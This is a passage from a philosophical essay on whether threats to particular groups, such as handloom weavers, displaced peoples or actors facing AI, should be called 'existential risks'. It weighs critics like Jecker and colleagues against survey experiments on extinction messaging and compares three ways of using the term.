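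One of Mitchell and Chaudhury's examples is Robin Hanson. In a 2008 book chapter, he reasoned that a hundred survivors could not run an industrial society and might have to start again as hunter-gatherers. He therefore suggested that a refuge could include people who already lived by foraging or growing their own food. Mitchell and Chaudhury took this as a proposal to imprison and enslave people of colour. In *Bizarre accusations*, Hanson answers that he meant to hire them, and asks how repopulating the world with people of colour would promote whiteness.

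Hanson is right about what the passage says. He wrote that the people would need enough discipline to wait peacefully, and said nothing about holding them by force. However, his chapter does present the return to farming and then to industry as the path that survivors would follow. But a hunter-gatherer might think the refuge had succeeded if everyone's grandchildren were still hunting and gathering. This criticism of what counts as recovery is easier to defend than a claim about Hanson's motives.

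The anthropologist Carey writes in *What is the plural of Apocalypse?* that the end of *a* world is always the end of *the* world for the people whose world it is. *The End of the World, for Whom?*, an essay from the climate justice movement, describes families who grew up in worlds that others had already shattered, and who never had full access to the world so many people now fear losing.

### Who speaks for all humanity

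A group can object to the way people talk about existential risk without wanting the label for itself. Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024) take this position in *AI and the falling sky*, though readers could easily mistake them for advocates of a wider term. They strictly apply a version of the standard definition that Bostrom wrote with Milan Ćirković in 2008. They count an AI that could wipe out humanity as an existential risk, but exclude algorithmic bias, misinformation, threats to privacy and the displacement of human creative work. By their classification, what the actors' union called an existential threat is a serious harm of another kind.

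Jecker, Atuire and colleagues want to change who gets attention. They argue that headlines about extinction distract from people whom AI already harms, and they ask for a "wide-angle lens" that takes in both. In *Beyond the robot apocalypse*, a shorter statement of the argument, they complain that faked facts and lost creative work "look inconsequential when stacked up against human annihilation".

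Jecker and colleagues also question who has the authority to speak for humanity. The philosopher William MacAskill asks his readers to imagine living through every human life, past and future, and takes this to be the moral point of view. Jecker and colleagues reply that the people who adopt this viewpoint are a narrow group, mostly from the technology industry and effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible. In 2022, *Time* magazine described the typical effective altruist as a white man in his twenties with a degree, living in North America or Europe. Jecker and colleagues add that adding up everyone's well-being impartially is a characteristically Western method, whereas the African ethic of *ubuntu* allows some partiality towards one's own community and people alive now.

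*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* accepts that nobody should dismiss existential risks entirely, but questions whether they matter most to people in the global South, where misinformation has already done damage in countries such as Kenya. It asks readers to keep in mind whose livelihood is at stake when people in the North express fear of these risks.

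Who belongs to a movement doesn't show that its calculations are wrong, just as the interests of people who warn about AI don't show that their warnings are false. But the standard definition also depends on value judgements, and similar people may easily agree on judgements that most of the world would reject. Jecker and colleagues therefore have a stronger case about the "loss of potential" half of the definition than about extinction.

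### Whether talk of extinction hides present harms

If warnings of extinction made people care less about ordinary harms, groups would have a practical reason to claim the word "existential" for themselves. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people, and registered their hypotheses in advance. The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

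Participants were in one of four groups. One group read five headlines with short introductions about AI wiping out humanity, another read five about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third read five about AI's benefits. The control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that style would not affect the answers. Participants then rated what harm AI was capable of causing, how likely that harm was in the next ten years, and how large the impact would be.

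The table shows the effect of reading the extinction headlines. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after adjustment for testing many hypotheses.

| What participants rated | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 to 5 | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
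| Likelihood of present harms | 1 to 10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms | 1 to 10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines changed people's views of extinction as expected, and they didn't consistently reduce concern about anything else. Only the fall of 0.42 in Study 2 suggests distraction. It narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance after the adjustment, and the effect did not reappear in the larger Study 3. Participants in every group of Study 3 thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

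The experiments measured how people who had signed up to take surveys reacted to a few headlines. The control group read nothing, so some of the effects could come from reading any news about AI. Participants could also rate every risk highly, whereas a government that spends money on one risk has less for the others. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that the experiments count against a simple version of the distraction argument, about what individuals worry about, but do not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulation. Jecker and colleagues could still be right about those.

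Campaigners have their own reason to doubt that the word "existential" attracts much attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for campaigning and policy organisations, report that messages about extinction have not moved the public to sustained action, and that concern rises more when messages mention lost jobs, damaged relationships or mental health. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, find exponential growth hard to imagine, and don't see themselves in stories about the end of humanity. A warning about the listener's own trade would at least overcome the last problem, which fits the security scholars' observation that people defend groups more readily than humanity. But such a warning might work just as well without the word "existential".

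### Objections to a wider term

One objection is that almost every major innovation would then count as an existential risk to some group. The railway put the coaches between Liverpool and Manchester out of business within three years, and electric light put lamplighters out of work more slowly. If these were existential catastrophes for the groups affected, calling AI an existential risk to some group barely distinguishes it from other major innovations.

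A defender of the wider term can answer by setting a threshold. Huggel and colleagues restrict the term to threats to life and basic needs. One might instead borrow Card's condition and count only groups that contribute significantly to their members' social identity. Either rule would exclude most lamplighters and normally include a people driven from its land. The handloom weavers would be a borderline case, depending on how poor they became or how much of their lives the loom had organised. This answer is workable, but which groups count then depends entirely on the threshold. Two people who disagree about the weavers would be disagreeing about hunger, or about what a Lancashire village was like, and could have that argument without using the term.

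The objection from scale is harder to answer. Greaves notes that existential catastrophes are so large that even a tiny reduction in their probability could plausibly have great expected value. That reasoning depends on how many lives are at stake, and a single group has far fewer than humanity. If a people of 100,000 faces a one-in-ten chance that everyone in it will be killed, the expected number of deaths is 10,000. A one-in-800,000 chance of human extinction gives the same expected number among the 8 billion people now alive. If one also counts Bostrom's 10<sup>16</sup> future lives, a one-in-a-trillion chance is enough.

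The argument for prioritizing existential risk counts the future lives that would be lost. When a way of life ends without killing anyone, that argument doesn't apply, because the children are still born. A weaver's great-grandchildren count as future lives whether or not they weave. Calling a group's loss of its way of life an "existential risk" therefore doesn't give it the same priority.

The best reply is to accept this and point out that numbers aren't the only reason to act. Jecker and colleagues argue that people who never exist because of an AI catastrophe are not wronged by it, while people who lose their homes or their work may be. Greaves and Bostrom can still say that the world would be worse if those future people never exist, even if nobody is wronged. But the argument gives a living group's claims a basis that a larger number of future people can't simply cancel.

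Probability also matters. Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, defends the rule that the greater the possible damage, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously. He suggests the risk in commercial aviation, about one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a very rough upper limit for the risk people should accept from AI that could end the species. He is defending attention to extinction against people who dismiss it, and he thinks good governance should cover near and distant risks together. But the rule applies to damage of any size. A smaller loss has to be more likely before it deserves attention, and the losses that threaten groups are often more likely. The weavers' losses, for example, were already happening by 1825.

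Groups can also ask for priority without calling the harms they face existential risks. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) responded to a public statement by AI scientists and executives calling for extinction to be treated as a global priority. They asked why the statement singled out extinction, and argued that inequality and the abuse of AI by governments and companies were as important and much more urgent, without relabelling those harms as existential.

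The remaining objection comes from securitisation theory. People who accept that something threatens a group's existence may also accept measures they would normally refuse. Huggel and colleagues mention COVID-19, which most experts did not regard as a risk to humanity's survival. People still described it as an existential threat to lives and livelihoods, which helped to justify extraordinary restrictions. Many of those restrictions may have been right, but calling the threat existential made it harder to treat them as an ordinary choice with drawbacks on both sides.

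A worse example is the slave-owners of Mississippi, a group that did not deserve protection. When the state left the United States in 1861, its convention declared that its position was "thoroughly identified with the institution of slavery" and that the only alternative to leaving was to submit to abolition. Slave-owners were right that abolition would end them as a class, but they described this as a threat to everything around them and used it to justify breaking up the country.

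Those who favour a wider term can reply that the standard sense carries the same danger on a larger scale. *Democratising Risk* says the dominant approach to existential risk holds that people have an overwhelming duty to prevent such catastrophes, through exceptional actions if necessary. If 10<sup>16</sup> lives are at stake, almost any measure can seem worth taking. Political theorists have long had this worry about all talk of the end of the world. *Apocalypse from below* recalls that liberals in the mid-twentieth century associated such talk with totalitarianism, and that some green thinkers now fear authoritarian responses to climate change. It adds that other theorists have recently defended apocalyptic talk.

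A weak group also doesn't gain emergency powers by calling a threat existential, because somebody powerful has to agree. Handloom weavers petitioned Parliament for years for a minimum wage and never got one. The actors used the word and then bargained in the usual way, with a 118-day strike that ended in a contract requiring studios to get performers' consent for digital copies of them and to pay for the copies. So the danger is greatest when the group already has an army or a government behind it.

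People who believe a warning that a weak group faces an existential risk may give up on the group. Farbotko and Campbell (2022) study atolls, the low coral islands that many people expect the sea to make uninhabitable. They point out that the evidence for this is not conclusive and that the islands are unlikely to be submerged in a single event. They also argue that talk of uninhabitability affects whether a place is habitable. A government that thinks an island is doomed may not build a school there, and young families may then leave because there isn't one.

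### Three usages compared

The disagreement leaves three options. People could reserve "existential" for risks to humanity, use it for anything but always name what is at risk, or describe the losses of groups in other words. Here is how someone taking each option would describe the same four cases.

| Case | Keep the term for humanity | Always name the referent | Use other words |
|---|---|---|---|
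| Handloom weavers | Not existential | Existential for handloom weaving as a trade and way of life | Loss of livelihood; cultural loss |
| A people destroyed by killing or dispersal | Not existential | Existential for that people | Genocide, where the law or Lemkin's concept applies; social death |
| A slave-owning class after abolition | Not existential | Existential for the class | The end of an unjust power |
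| Humanity, if it died out or permanently lost its potential | Existential | Existential for humanity | Extinction; permanent loss of humanity's potential |

Reserving the term for humanity gives it a single technical meaning, so readers who see a risk called existential know which argument for priority to expect and can check it. But "not existential" then describes what happened to the weavers, a destroyed people and the slave-owners alike, and in ordinary English it sounds like "not so bad". CAPAS, a centre at Heidelberg University that studies apocalypses, complains that the field's methods are callous towards historical mass violence, including genocides. Bostrom's grids do rank genocide among the most severe things that can happen to its victims, but few people who hear the term have seen the grids, so they can understandably take it as an insult.

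Saying who or what is threatened avoids that and takes only a few extra words. "AI is an existential threat to illustrators" and "AI is an existential threat to humanity" can each be true or false, and the evidence for one is mostly irrelevant to the other. Being specific also makes it harder to use a claim about a profession to demand emergency powers, or to conclude from humanity's survival that nobody in particular has much to lose. The rule is just as useful for people who speak for humanity, because they have to say whether they mean every human being, the descendants of some of them, or a civilisation like their own.

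It gives no guidance on what to do, though. It describes a destroyed people and an abolished class of slave-owners in the same way, as the group-relative formula did, so the reader has to supply the moral difference. Plainer words make that difference clearer. "Genocide" identifies a crime and implies that somebody committed it, and "social death" describes what the victims lost. For these cases "existential" adds very little, and it may even make what happened sound like an accident.

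The weavers' loss is harder to name. "Unemployment" leaves out the singing in the loom-shop and the father with nothing left to teach, "cultural loss" is broad enough to include a museum fire, and "social death" is far too strong for people who still had their families, neighbours and chapels. The lack of a suitable term probably explains much of the appeal of calling such a loss existential. The phrase "existential for handloom weaving" is clear enough if the writer also explains how the weavers lived afterwards.
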